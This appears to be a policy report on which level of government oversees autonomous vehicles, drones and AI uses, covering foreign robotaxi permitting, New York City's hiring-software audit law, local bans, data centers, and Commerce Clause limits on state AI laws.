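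The European Union also has authority over vehicle design. Its approval of a vehicle type is valid in every member country, but for Level 4 vehicles it covers only small series of up to 1,500, according to the German parliament's research service in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026). Each country still controls permission to operate, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The research service found that studies and industry groups saw the lack of internationally harmonized rules as the biggest obstacle to wide adoption, because manufacturers need to sell outside Germany to make the vehicles profitable.

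Shenzhen, a city in southern China, has far more control than any American city. China's national legislature gave it special lawmaking powers in 1992, and the city used them to adopt rules for automated vehicles that took effect in August 2022. They work roughly as follows:

1. A company applies to the city's transport, industry and police departments to test its vehicles or run a demonstration.
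2. A vehicle without national approval can enter the city's own product catalogue if it meets local standards.
3. The city's traffic police register it.
4. A fully driverless vehicle may run only in the areas and on the roads that the traffic police designate.
5. A company that wants to carry paying passengers needs a transport permit.

In China, even design approval is partly a city matter, though being listed in Shenzhen's catalogue doesn't give a car the right to drive in Beijing. National ministries also started their own pilot program in November 2023. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, an opinion piece against differing American state rules, credits China's progress partly to national policies that allow local experiments. China's example is better evidence for national goals than for uniform rules.

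Japan gives a local government a say, but no veto. Under changes to its Road Traffic Act that took effect in April 2023, these steps apply to Level 4 services:

1. The national transport ministry approves the driving system and the conditions in which it may work.
2. The operator submits a plan to the public safety commission of the prefecture, a regional body that also issues driving licenses and oversees the police.
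3. Before it decides, the commission asks the transport ministry about the vehicle and the mayor of each municipality on the route about the service.
4. A company that charges passengers also needs a license under national transport law.

Eiheiji, a small town whose driverless carts run along a former railway line, was the site of the first such permission in May 2023.

British local authorities can do more than give an opinion. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out this process:

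1. The national government authorizes a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally.
2. A company takes legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator oversees journeys with no responsible person aboard.
3. A passenger service can get a permit from the national government in England, or from the Scottish or Welsh government.
4. If the service resembles a taxi or minicab, the permit also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which is usually a council and in London is Transport for London.

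The government planned to allow pilot services from 2026 and to bring the full Act into force in 2027.

These cars would all make similar trips, yet the city's role ranges from writing the rules in Shenzhen to advising in Japan. The comparison also weakens the idea that American cities have so little authority because they are legally weak. British councils and Chinese cities have no constitutional protection against their national governments either, but those governments chose to give them a real say. German municipalities have a constitutional right to self-government, within the limits of the law, but state authorities still approve the operating area.

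Existing licensing powers explain who got authority well in three of the four countries. British councils got a veto over taxi-like services because they already license taxis, and Japan's public safety commissions already licensed drivers. Germany kept authority divided between the KBA and the states, even for cars driven remotely by a person, in rules that took effect in December 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *Germany*. Shenzhen fits this explanation less well, because the national government gave it unusual powers so that it could experiment.

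### A drone over one neighborhood

Newton, a suburb of Boston, passed a drone ordinance in December 2016, mainly to protect residents' privacy. Michael Singer, a resident with a federal drone pilot certificate, challenged four of its rules in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a case in the federal trial court for Massachusetts:

- Owners had to register every drone with the city.
- Nobody could fly below 400 feet over private property without the owner's permission.
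- Nobody could fly over city property at any height without the city's permission.
- Nobody could fly a drone beyond the operator's line of sight.

Judge William Young struck down all four of the Newton rules at issue. The two permission rules together amounted to a near-total ban, because federal rules already kept drones below 400 feet except near tall structures. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had said that federal registration was exclusive. Newton's line-of-sight rule allowed no waivers, though the FAA's did.

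Young did not accept Singer's argument that federal law left cities no role. The FAA had listed land use, zoning, privacy, trespass and policing as matters that generally stay with state and local governments. Newton kept its bans on using drones for surveillance and on interfering with manned aircraft, along with a $50 fine after a first warning. Singer had not challenged those rules, so the court didn't decide whether they were valid. It also left Newton free to redraft the others.

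This was the first time a federal court had struck down a local drone ordinance, according to Daily Journal's *Local Drone Law Preempted in first of its kind ruling* (2017). A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and Young's reasoning on registration relied on deference to an FAA fact sheet, a practice the Supreme Court narrowed in 2019. Still, the case is hard to explain under the hypothesis, because a drone weighing a few pounds may never leave one neighborhood, yet a city has less control over its flight than over a taxi.

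The federal government regulates drone flights but does not decide whether a robotaxi may use a road. This difference owes more to law that existed before either machine than to the risk of harm across state lines. Congress had declared exclusive national sovereignty over American airspace, and it made no such claim over roads. The usual justification for federal control of drones is that they share the sky with airliners, so a local mistake could kill people from anywhere, but a robotaxi on a freeway could also kill travelers from other states.

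### Dividing the work as well as the machines

Several governments share oversight of road vehicles, which has at least four parts: approving the design, permitting operation, managing streets, and responding to incidents. In the United States, robotaxis and driverless trucks differ greatly in how far they travel, but the federal government sets design standards for both, states permit both to operate, and local governments manage the streets. Governors, mayors and counties defended much the same division to Congress in the National Governors Association's *State, Territory, and Local Governments Urge Congress to Preserve Roadway Authority*.

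Boundary crossing explains more when vehicle design, permission to operate and curb management are considered separately. Designs cross boundaries because manufacturers want to sell the same vehicle everywhere, and design approval has moved up to national governments and, in Europe, partly to the EU. Curbs are fixed in place, and cities usually manage them. Permission to operate falls between the two and has mostly followed older licensing powers.

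The division by function also fails to fit some cases. Shenzhen can handle all four parts for a car in its local catalogue. For drones, the FAA controls flight as well as design, and the city is left with matters such as privacy, which aren't among the four. In Texas, companies needed no specific permission to operate between 2017 and the new state rules, so regulators had little to do in that part.

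Design and operation are also hard to separate when software does the driving. Waymo's federal recall and California's freeway ban both came after cars entered construction zones.

Incident response is the most local of the four parts, but even there cities do the work and mostly lack the authority. City crews free people from locked cars and tow stalled ones, and NACTO suggests that the best way to move a car without a steering wheel in an emergency may be to push it with a larger vehicle. Cities usually pay for robotaxi work from their general funds because no robotaxi fees cover it. Each company has its own emergency procedure, and NACTO expects crews to be overwhelmed as more companies arrive. A single procedure would help every fire department, but few cities can require one.

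## What can a city or state oversee when AI is used in one place?

A use of AI is local if the people affected, the decision and the organization using the system are all in one jurisdiction, even if another company built the model elsewhere. For example, an employer in Manhattan might use software to rank applicants for a job in its Manhattan office, or a landlord might use software to set the rent on a building. The vendor's servers are usually somewhere else too, but the effects stay in one place. If oversight should depend on how far a system's effects reach, these uses are the strongest candidates for city or state control.

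### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has left more evidence than any other local AI law. The city council passed it in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment in hiring or promotion. Under City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses such a tool must do three things:

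1. Have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before using it.
2. Publish a summary of the results on its website.
3. Tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool will assess.

Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation.

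The city had to define use "in the city", since the software could be running anywhere. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, ties it mainly to the job. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law applies if the job is at a New York office at least part of the time, or is fully remote but associated with a New York office. The duty to notify covers only applicants who live in the city, so if a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, applies for a job in Manhattan, the employer needs an audit but doesn't have to tell her about the tool.

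The main number in a bias audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool advances, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. In an example from the city's rules, a tool advances 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), the most selected group. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.436 / 0.517 = 0.84. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

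Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discriminatory effect. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break other laws against discrimination.

The ratio can also hide bias. The city lets a vendor pool data from several employers, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish pooled ratios from those for a single position. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. For the first job the tool advances 50 men and 30 women, and for the second it advances 30 men and 50 women. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 1.0 because the tool advanced 80 men and 80 women in total.

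Missing data also make the ratios less reliable. The city's example leaves out 250 applicants whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If it advanced every one, the ratio would rise to 1.27. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, did this calculation for real audits, 83% of which lacked race or sex data for some applicants. They found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, but acknowledged that this relied on an extreme assumption. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

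### How employers responded

Few employers have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for them at 391 employers, as a job seeker would, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick's team searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500.

These low numbers don't prove that employers are breaking the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. One test is whether the tool's output counts for more than any other factor. Under this test, the law covers a score that counts for 40% of a decision if an interview and references count for 30% each, but not if the interview counts for the other 60%. An outsider can't see these weights. A missing audit might mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or has done an audit and kept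 it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

Employers also have a reason to stay silent. The maximum fine for a year of daily violations is about $547,500, while a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit could help the people suing. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers as suggesting that lawyers may advise clients that ignoring the law is less risky. Silence from employers with low ratios could explain why Wright's team found ratios above 0.8 in nearly all the audits they read. In Gerchick's larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. But each audit reports many ratios, so one low ratio is less alarming, especially for a small group of applicants.

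Some published audits can't show how a hiring tool treats anyone. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few past applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Some New York companies stopped using the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It is unclear whether applicants gained, because no law requires an audit of the human recruiters who replaced the software.

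### How the city enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, Hoodline (2026) reported. One reason was that complaints got lost. When the auditors made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Another reason is that job seekers can't complain about a tool they don't know is being used.

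DCWP checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 had published something, so the comparison does not cover the much larger number of companies that had not.

In response, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits, so it benefits from stricter enforcement.

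The council had given the job to a department that did not want to be thought of as an AI regulator. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its commissioner at the time told the council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Her successor, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the department now has more money, more staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Levine's strategy relies on enforcing existing laws, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported after the council's first citywide hearing on AI in October. If enforcement improves, that would suggest the earlier failure came more from a shortage of staff than from a limit on what cities can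 do.

States have learned from New York City's Local Law 144 and chosen different rules. Connecticut's SB 5, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on the city's law but drops the bias audit. It requires employers to tell applicants about the tool and the data it uses, and courts may consider any testing for bias when they hear a discrimination claim. In Illinois, using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation since January 2026, as Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. Under the Illinois law, unlike New York City's, a discriminatory result can itself be illegal. But a worker or the state still has to prove the effect, and without a required audit the evidence may be hard to get.

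### Bans on facial recognition

San Francisco avoided most of these problems in 2019 by banning its own police and other agencies from using facial recognition. A city can stop its employees from using software without evaluating it or getting any information from the vendor. Supervisors amended the ban within months because the first version was so broad that it could have barred city-issued iPhones that unlock with the user's face.

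Police in a city that restricts facial recognition can still get results from outside agencies or private groups. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which had a similar ban, received results from a neighboring department at least 13 times. In New Orleans, where an ordinance limited how police could use the technology, the Post reported in 2025 that a private nonprofit had been running facial recognition on its own cameras and sending alerts to officers. The bans probably did prevent routine use, since a police department with its own system would have run far more searches. But they depended on officers reporting the searches they requested.

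Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020, banning facial recognition by city agencies and, from January 2021, by private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops and restaurants. People can sue a business that breaks the rule for their damages or $1,000 a day, whichever is greater. This lets customers enforce the ban without city inspectors, as long as they can find out that a camera is matching their faces. The ordinance has exceptions, including for people unlocking their own phones and for uses that another law requires. It applies only within the city, so a chain can remove the software from its Portland stores and keep it in the suburbs.

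### Bans on rent-setting software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that the company used competing landlords' private data to help them avoid competing on price. That year, White House economists estimated that algorithmic pricing cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month. RealPage has blamed high rents on a shortage of housing.

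In 2024, San Francisco became the first city to ban the sale and use of software that combines competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents. Philadelphia, Minneapolis, Berkeley and other cities then passed their own bans. Unlike Local Law 144, San Francisco's ordinance applies to the vendor as well as the customer, even though the vendor is based in another state.

RealPage sued Berkeley in April 2025, arguing that the city's ban violated its freedom of speech because the software gives landlords lawful advice. It made a similar argument against New York State in November, after the state passed its own ban. A city can reply that it may stop competitors from coordinating prices, whether they do it through software or in person. Most AI systems produce words or recommendations, so if courts accepted the free-speech argument broadly, cities would find it hard to restrict many kinds of AI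 advice.

RealPage could also comply by changing the product. It has offered versions that don't use nonpublic data, and an ordinance written like San Francisco's doesn't cover landlords who use them. That ordinance has worked if the shared data caused the harm, but not if landlords can still raise rents together because they all follow similar software trained on public listings.

The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which the company agreed to in November 2025, applies to landlords across the country, whereas each ordinance protects the tenants of one city. Under the settlement, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents and would train its models only on private data at least 12 months old. However, the cities' bans were in force before the federal case ended.

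### Data centers

Data centers are the part of the AI industry most fixed in place, and they draw on the local water supply. Local governments control zoning and set noise limits, and many own the water utility. State commissions usually regulate what customers pay for electricity, while federal regulators oversee wholesale power and transmission between states.

David Beier, once chief domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, argues in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* that states and localities should keep this authority. He notes that data centers affect power grids, water supplies and property values, which state utility commissions and environmental agencies have managed for decades. He would still give the federal government the main role in cybersecurity and national defense.

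Madison, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium on large new data centers in January 2026 so that it could write zoning rules for them. Other places have refused particular projects. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data center that would have used city water. The vote protected the city's water but did not stop the project. The developer kept the site, which lies outside the city, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. The state's utility regulator approved an electricity contract for the project that December.

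The usual argument against local control is that people near a data center live with the noise and the power lines, while people across the country benefit from the AI systems it runs. Councils that consider only their own residents will therefore refuse too many projects, and the country will get too few data centers. In 2025, former US senator Kyrsten Sinema lobbied the council of Chandler, Arizona, to approve a data center. She warned that federal preemption was coming and urged the city to approve the project while it could still influence the terms, but the council rejected it 7–0.

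The argument has two weaknesses. Companies can pay a community to accept the drawbacks, mostly through property taxes, and Loudoun County in Virginia gets a large share of its local tax revenue this way. A community's refusal matters less if the company can build in the next county, as Project Blue's developer did. It would matter much more if many places refused at once, or if the project needed a rare combination of land and power.

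Electricity costs can also spread beyond the place that approved the project. The grid operator PJM serves all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. Its independent market monitor calculated that data centers added more than $9 billion to the cost of reserving power plants for 2025–26. Households in places that never voted on a data center pay some of that cost, so a council that wants the tax revenue may approve too many. Zoning suits local control because noise and land use affect the immediate area, but a city council can't manage the effects on a regional grid.

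Regulating a building gives a city little control over the AI inside it. Madison could limit a data center's noise, but it would have no practical way to check which models ran there or what people in other states used them for.

### Buying AI

A city can also set conditions as a customer. It can refuse to buy software that detects potholes or answers residents' questions unless it sees evidence that the software is accurate. It doesn't need regulatory power to do this. The Supreme Court has held that the Dormant Commerce Clause generally doesn't apply when a state is acting as a buyer or seller.

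A city or state can't use its purchasing to regulate conduct unrelated to the purchase where federal law governs that conduct. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin policy of refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly violated federal labor law, because the policy worked as an extra punishment. A city could probably require bias testing of the hiring software it buys, but a refusal to buy office chairs from any company that used untested hiring software would be harder to defend in court.

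On its own, a small city has little bargaining power with a large vendor. San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition in 2023 to deal with this, and hundreds of public agencies have joined. The coalition publishes standard documents that any member can use, including a fact sheet on which a vendor describes its system's training data, performance and known limits. A vendor that fills it in for San José can send it to other cities, so meeting each new customer's requirements takes little extra work. But the vendor chooses what to disclose, and few cities have staff who can check it.

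Cities also decide on their own use of AI. In September 2026 New York City announced a moratorium on generative AI in its schools, which it can do because it runs them. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) calls the moratorium the broadest in the nation. The city has had more trouble keeping track of the AI its other agencies use, because it relies on them to report their own tools. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (Route Fifty, 2026) lists this reliance among the state auditors' concerns. The year's report did include a record number of algorithmic tools.

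*Congress must preserve state authority in AI governance*, a StateScoop article by computer scientists Larry Medsker and Jeremy Epstein, argues that contracts are a poor substitute for general rules. It argues that if Congress barred states from regulating AI, agencies would have to write protections into one contract at a time, which would recreate the patchwork that Congress wants to avoid. A contract also protects only the people the government deals with, so a city that buys fair hiring software for itself does nothing for applicants to private companies.

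### Small staffs and distant developers

Even New York, the largest city in the United States, assigned enforcement of its hiring law to a department without AI specialists. Smaller cities will find enforcement harder, so rules that need little technical judgment are more realistic for them. An inspector can measure the noise from a data center or check whether a police department has bought a facial recognition license, but judging whether a hiring tool was trained on biased data takes technical expertise.

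The developer is often the only company able to answer such questions, but Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, and DCWP states that the vendor that built a tool is not responsible for its audit. Wright and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of city power, since New York can regulate employers in the city but not developers based elsewhere. San Francisco's rent ordinance suggests that cities have somewhat more power than that, because it restricts what an outside vendor may sell locally. Getting information from an outside vendor is harder, because a city agency generally needs help from another state's courts to enforce a subpoena there, and the vendor may stop selling in the city rather than comply. Some states have put duties on developers directly, as Colorado did in 2024.

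Defenders of local control reply that local officials see harms first. Medsker and Epstein make this argument for states, which they think can act on new harms before those harms become national crises. San Francisco's fire department noticed stalled robotaxis years before the state had rules for them, and people living near a noisy data center will hear it before federal officials do.

The argument is weaker for harms that nobody can see from one place. A rejected applicant doesn't know how the software treated thousands of others, and two complaints in two years suggest that very few New Yorkers suspected a violation. Tenants could see their rents rising but not whether their landlords were sharing data. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, brought RealPage's role to wide attention in 2022 with an investigation that covered several cities. A city can still act on such a harm once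 somebody finds it, but finding it usually takes data from many places or from inside the company.

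## Can one state regulate an AI service sold nationwide?

A state can usually regulate how a nationwide AI service treats people inside the state. Its legal authority to tell developers how to build their models is much weaker, although no court appears to have decided such a case.

New York City's hiring law applies mainly to jobs in the city, so it rarely changes anything for applicants elsewhere. But a chatbot company can serve all fifty states with one model, so one state's rule might change the product for everybody. No federal statute settles which state rules such a company must follow. The main limits on states are the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Dormant Commerce Clause, under which courts struck down Illinois's mudguard rule for trucks.

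### The Pike test

When a law treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike, courts apply the Dormant Commerce Clause using a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). An Arizona official ordered a company to pack its Arizona cantaloupes inside the state so buyers would know where they were grown. The company had been trucking them 31 miles to its packing shed in California, and a second shed would have cost about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the company because Arizona's interest in its melons' reputation was too slight to justify that cost.

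A court applying the test works through these questions:

1. Does the law discriminate against businesses from other states? If so, it will almost certainly fail.
2. Does it serve a legitimate local purpose?
3. How much does it burden commerce between states?
4. Is that burden "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits? The court may also ask whether a less burdensome law would have worked as well.

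Under the Pike test, courts strike down a state law only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, and the word "clearly" favors the state. Courts will probably uphold a law that brings local benefits worth 10 and costs outsiders 12, even though the country as a whole loses. The same law would fail Oates's comparison of costs. The Pike test therefore blocks only the worst cases of one state burdening others, and does not show which level of government is best.

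### Two invented laws

Suppose a company has 100 million American users, 3.5 million of them in Ohio. Ohio requires the company to tell people in the state that its chatbot is an AI. The law applies equally to companies from Ohio and elsewhere, and preventing deception is a legitimate purpose. If the notice costs $350,000 to build and maintain, the company spends ten cents per Ohio user. It can show the notice only in Ohio, or to everyone at little extra cost. Because the burden is small, a court should readily uphold the law.

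A similar question came up with email in 2001, when Washington State's supreme court upheld the state's ban on misleading commercial messages in a case against an Oregon man who sent up to a million a week. The court thought the law's only burden on him was having to be truthful.

Suppose Ohio requires any company doing business there to retrain every model it offers, anywhere, to meet a fairness standard that Ohio officials wrote. This law also treats all companies alike, and reducing bias is a legitimate purpose. But if retraining costs $70 million and the company spreads that evenly over its 100 million users, each pays 70 cents, and people outside Ohio pay about $67.5 million of the total. They also have to use a model trained to Ohio's standard, though they can't vote there. If Michigan's standard conflicts with Ohio's, no single model can satisfy both.

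The retraining law would probably fail at the last step, because Ohio could protect its residents at much lower cost by testing the answers they receive. Ohio would have a better chance if the law covered only models offered in Ohio, because it would then resemble a California law on pork that the Supreme Court upheld in 2023.

### From the early internet to pork

Courts used to be more suspicious of state rules that affected a national market, especially online. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal trial judge in New York, Loretta Preska, blocked a state law that made it a crime to send minors sexual material harmful to them over the internet. A website owner in California could not reliably tell whether a reader was in New York, and so would have had to follow New York's law for every reader or risk prosecution.

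Preska found that the law in effect regulated conduct outside New York, and that its burden on interstate commerce exceeded its local benefits. New York could do little about websites abroad, for example, so the law would not protect children very well. She also thought the internet needed uniform national rules, as railroads did. Her ruling did not bind other courts, but its reasoning became the standard argument against state internet laws.

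*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened that argument. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, even if the farm was in another state. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, nearly all of it from other states. Farm groups alleged that compliance would raise production costs by 9.2%, or more than $13 a pig, and cost producers $290 million to $348 million in total.

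All nine justices agreed that a law isn't automatically invalid because it changes what people do in other states. They split 5–4 in California's favor on whether the farm groups could continue with their Pike claim. Four justices in the majority thought the groups had not alleged a substantial enough burden. The other five thought they had, but one of them, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, voted against the claim because she thought judges can't weigh money against the moral value of treating pigs better. The four dissenters would have let the claim go forward.

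It mattered that the farmers could raise all their pigs to California's standard, keep separate pigs for California, or stop selling there. A developer facing Ohio's narrower retraining law could likewise retrain its main model, train another one for Ohio, or leave the state.

But the second option costs a developer much more than a farmer, who can set aside some barns. A developer may have to pay for a second training run to serve 3.5% of its users. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, predicts that Pike claims will be strongest when a company can't leave the state's market, separate its products or pass on its costs. By that reasoning, the narrower law might survive, since the company can still leave.

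States still can't regulate every out-of-state transaction that affects their residents. Minnesota tried to limit price increases on generic drugs, including sales from manufacturers to wholesalers in other states. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota blocked the law in its *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2023), and an appeals court agreed in 2025. But in *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), another judge of the same district court refused to block Minnesota's ban on nonstick cookware containing PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals. That ban applied to products sold in Minnesota, while the drug law also covered sales outside the state.

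### What the Texas pornography case adds

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law requiring websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court noted how much the internet had changed since the 1990s. It decided whether the law violated the First Amendment and did not decide any question about the Dormant Commerce Clause.

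Some commentators nevertheless use the case to defend state AI laws. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that the ruling removes the factual basis of *Pataki*, because websites can now detect visitors' locations and adjust what they show, so a company can obey one state's law without changing its service elsewhere.

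The point about technology is right, but *Paxton* is weak support for it. Checking a visitor's age is different from finding their location, and a burden that the First Amendment allows could still be too great under *Pike*. Pornhub's response to Texas is better evidence. It blocked visitors from the state in 2024 while still serving other states, which would have been very difficult for the publishers in *Pataki*.

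### Telephone calls and separability

Telephone regulators have already faced this question. The Communications Act of 1934 gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authority over interstate calls and left calls within a state to that state. This division depends on separability, the ability to regulate the in-state part of a service separately from the interstate part.

*Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) was a dispute over depreciation, meaning how quickly phone companies could write off the cost of their equipment. Faster write-offs allowed higher prices. The FCC wanted the states to use its schedule, partly because the same wires and switches carried both in-state and interstate calls. The Supreme Court ruled for the states because the cost of the equipment could be divided between the two kinds of calls, even though the equipment itself couldn't be.

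For example, suppose a $100 switch carries 75% local calls and 25% interstate calls. The FCC writes off the $25 interstate share over five years, or $5 a year, and the state writes off the $75 local share over ten years, or $7.50 a year. Each government can use its own schedule without interfering with the other's.

Internet calls were harder to divide into in-state and interstate calls. Vonage's service worked over any broadband connection, so a customer from Minneapolis could take the adapter to a Los Angeles hotel and keep using a Minneapolis number. A call between two Minneapolis numbers might actually be between people in California and Illinois, and Vonage had no business reason to know where they were. When Minnesota tried to regulate Vonage as a telephone company, requiring state certification, published prices and a plan for emergency calls, the company couldn't easily apply those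 rules only to calls within Minnesota.

In 2004 the FCC set aside Minnesota's order, finding that separating in-state calls was impractical and that the state's rules conflicted with the federal policy of regulating such services lightly. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2007, agreeing that Vonage didn't have to build a system for locating callers just so that a state could regulate its in-state calls. But the court added that new technology might justify revisiting the question, and the FCC had said in 2006 that a provider able to track where calls took place would lose its protection from state regulation.

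The Vonage decision does not directly limit state AI laws, because the FCC was using power that Congress had given it over interstate calls, and no federal agency has similar power over chatbots. Separability is still useful for estimating the burden under Pike, since a state law imposes little on people elsewhere if companies can confine their changes to that state.

### Which AI rules can a company confine to one state?

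Most chatbot companies can estimate a user's location from the internet address, or ask for it. The estimate is sometimes wrong, especially near a border or when someone hides their address, but a law can ask for reasonable efforts. Whether the company can then limit a change to that user depends on which part of the service has to change:

| What the state requires | What the company changes | Can it limit the change to one state? |
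|---|---|---|
| A notice that the chatbot is an AI | The screen | Yes, cheaply |
| No realistic nude images of real people | A filter or setting | Yes |
| Different answers to some kinds of question | Instructions, or extra training on top of the model | Yes, but it must test and maintain another version |
| No use of certain data in training | The original training run | Only by training a second model |
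| A public summary of the training data | A document | No, but publishing it may cost little |

The last row shows that a rule can be impossible to confine to one state and still not be very burdensome. Once a company publishes a summary for California, people in Ohio can read it too, but that matters only if the summary is expensive to write or reveals valuable secrets.

A dispute in Minnesota involves a rule that a company can follow in one state without changing its service elsewhere. Since August 1, 2026, the state has banned tools that turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image. Elon Musk's company X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the law. But it also disabled the feature for users in Minnesota, according to *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). The state's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for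 a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites the company's own sworn statement to show that X.AI could switch the feature off selectively.

After the change, X.AI reported blocking or restricting over 10% more image-editing requests from Minnesota, and some of those may have been harmless. The law also can't fully protect Minnesotans, because someone in Wisconsin could use another company's tool on a photo of a person in Minneapolis.

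The user's location is less useful when the developer doesn't deal with the user. The developer might sell access to its model to a software company in Texas, whose product reaches someone in Ohio. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the developer has no practical way to switch off a feature for one state. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, emphasize this problem. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), they extend the objection to New York's frontier-model law, which could cover a developer that never dealt with anyone in New York.

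### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed an order on December 11, 2025, that treated differing state AI laws as a threat to a national industry. Congress had twice declined to block such laws, and an executive order can't do it alone. Trump instead directed federal officials to use the powers they already had:

- The Attorney General would create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, including under the Commerce Clause.
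- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws and say when states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.
- The FCC would consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful" AI outputs.
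- White House advisers would draft a law for Congress, leaving states their authority over child safety, data center infrastructure and their own purchases of AI.

The Justice Department created the task force on January 9, 2026. The Commerce Department's list and the FTC's statement were both due by March 11, but neither had appeared, according to an article the Washington Legal Foundation published in June.

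Lawyers at Ropes & Gray doubted several of the order's legal theories. States commonly enforce consumer protection laws alongside the FTC, so it is hard to argue that the FTC's own law overrides theirs. The FCC's power to override state law covers telecommunications services, and the order doesn't explain why an AI model would be one. The firm also thought the Commerce Clause theory was vulnerable, because most state AI laws don't favor local developers and because companies may find it easier to limit an AI model by location than to limit a website that way.

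In November 2026 the Justice Department created a new task force to coordinate its cases on AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). This task force has a different job from the one that challenges state laws.

### X.AI against Colorado

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, was the broadest state law on automated decisions. It covered "high-risk" systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Developers and the companies using their systems had to disclose information, assess risks and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended unequal results for different groups. After delays, the law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

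X.AI sued on April 9 to challenge the Colorado AI Act. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company argued that the law restricted speech, regulated out-of-state companies and burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied equal protection.

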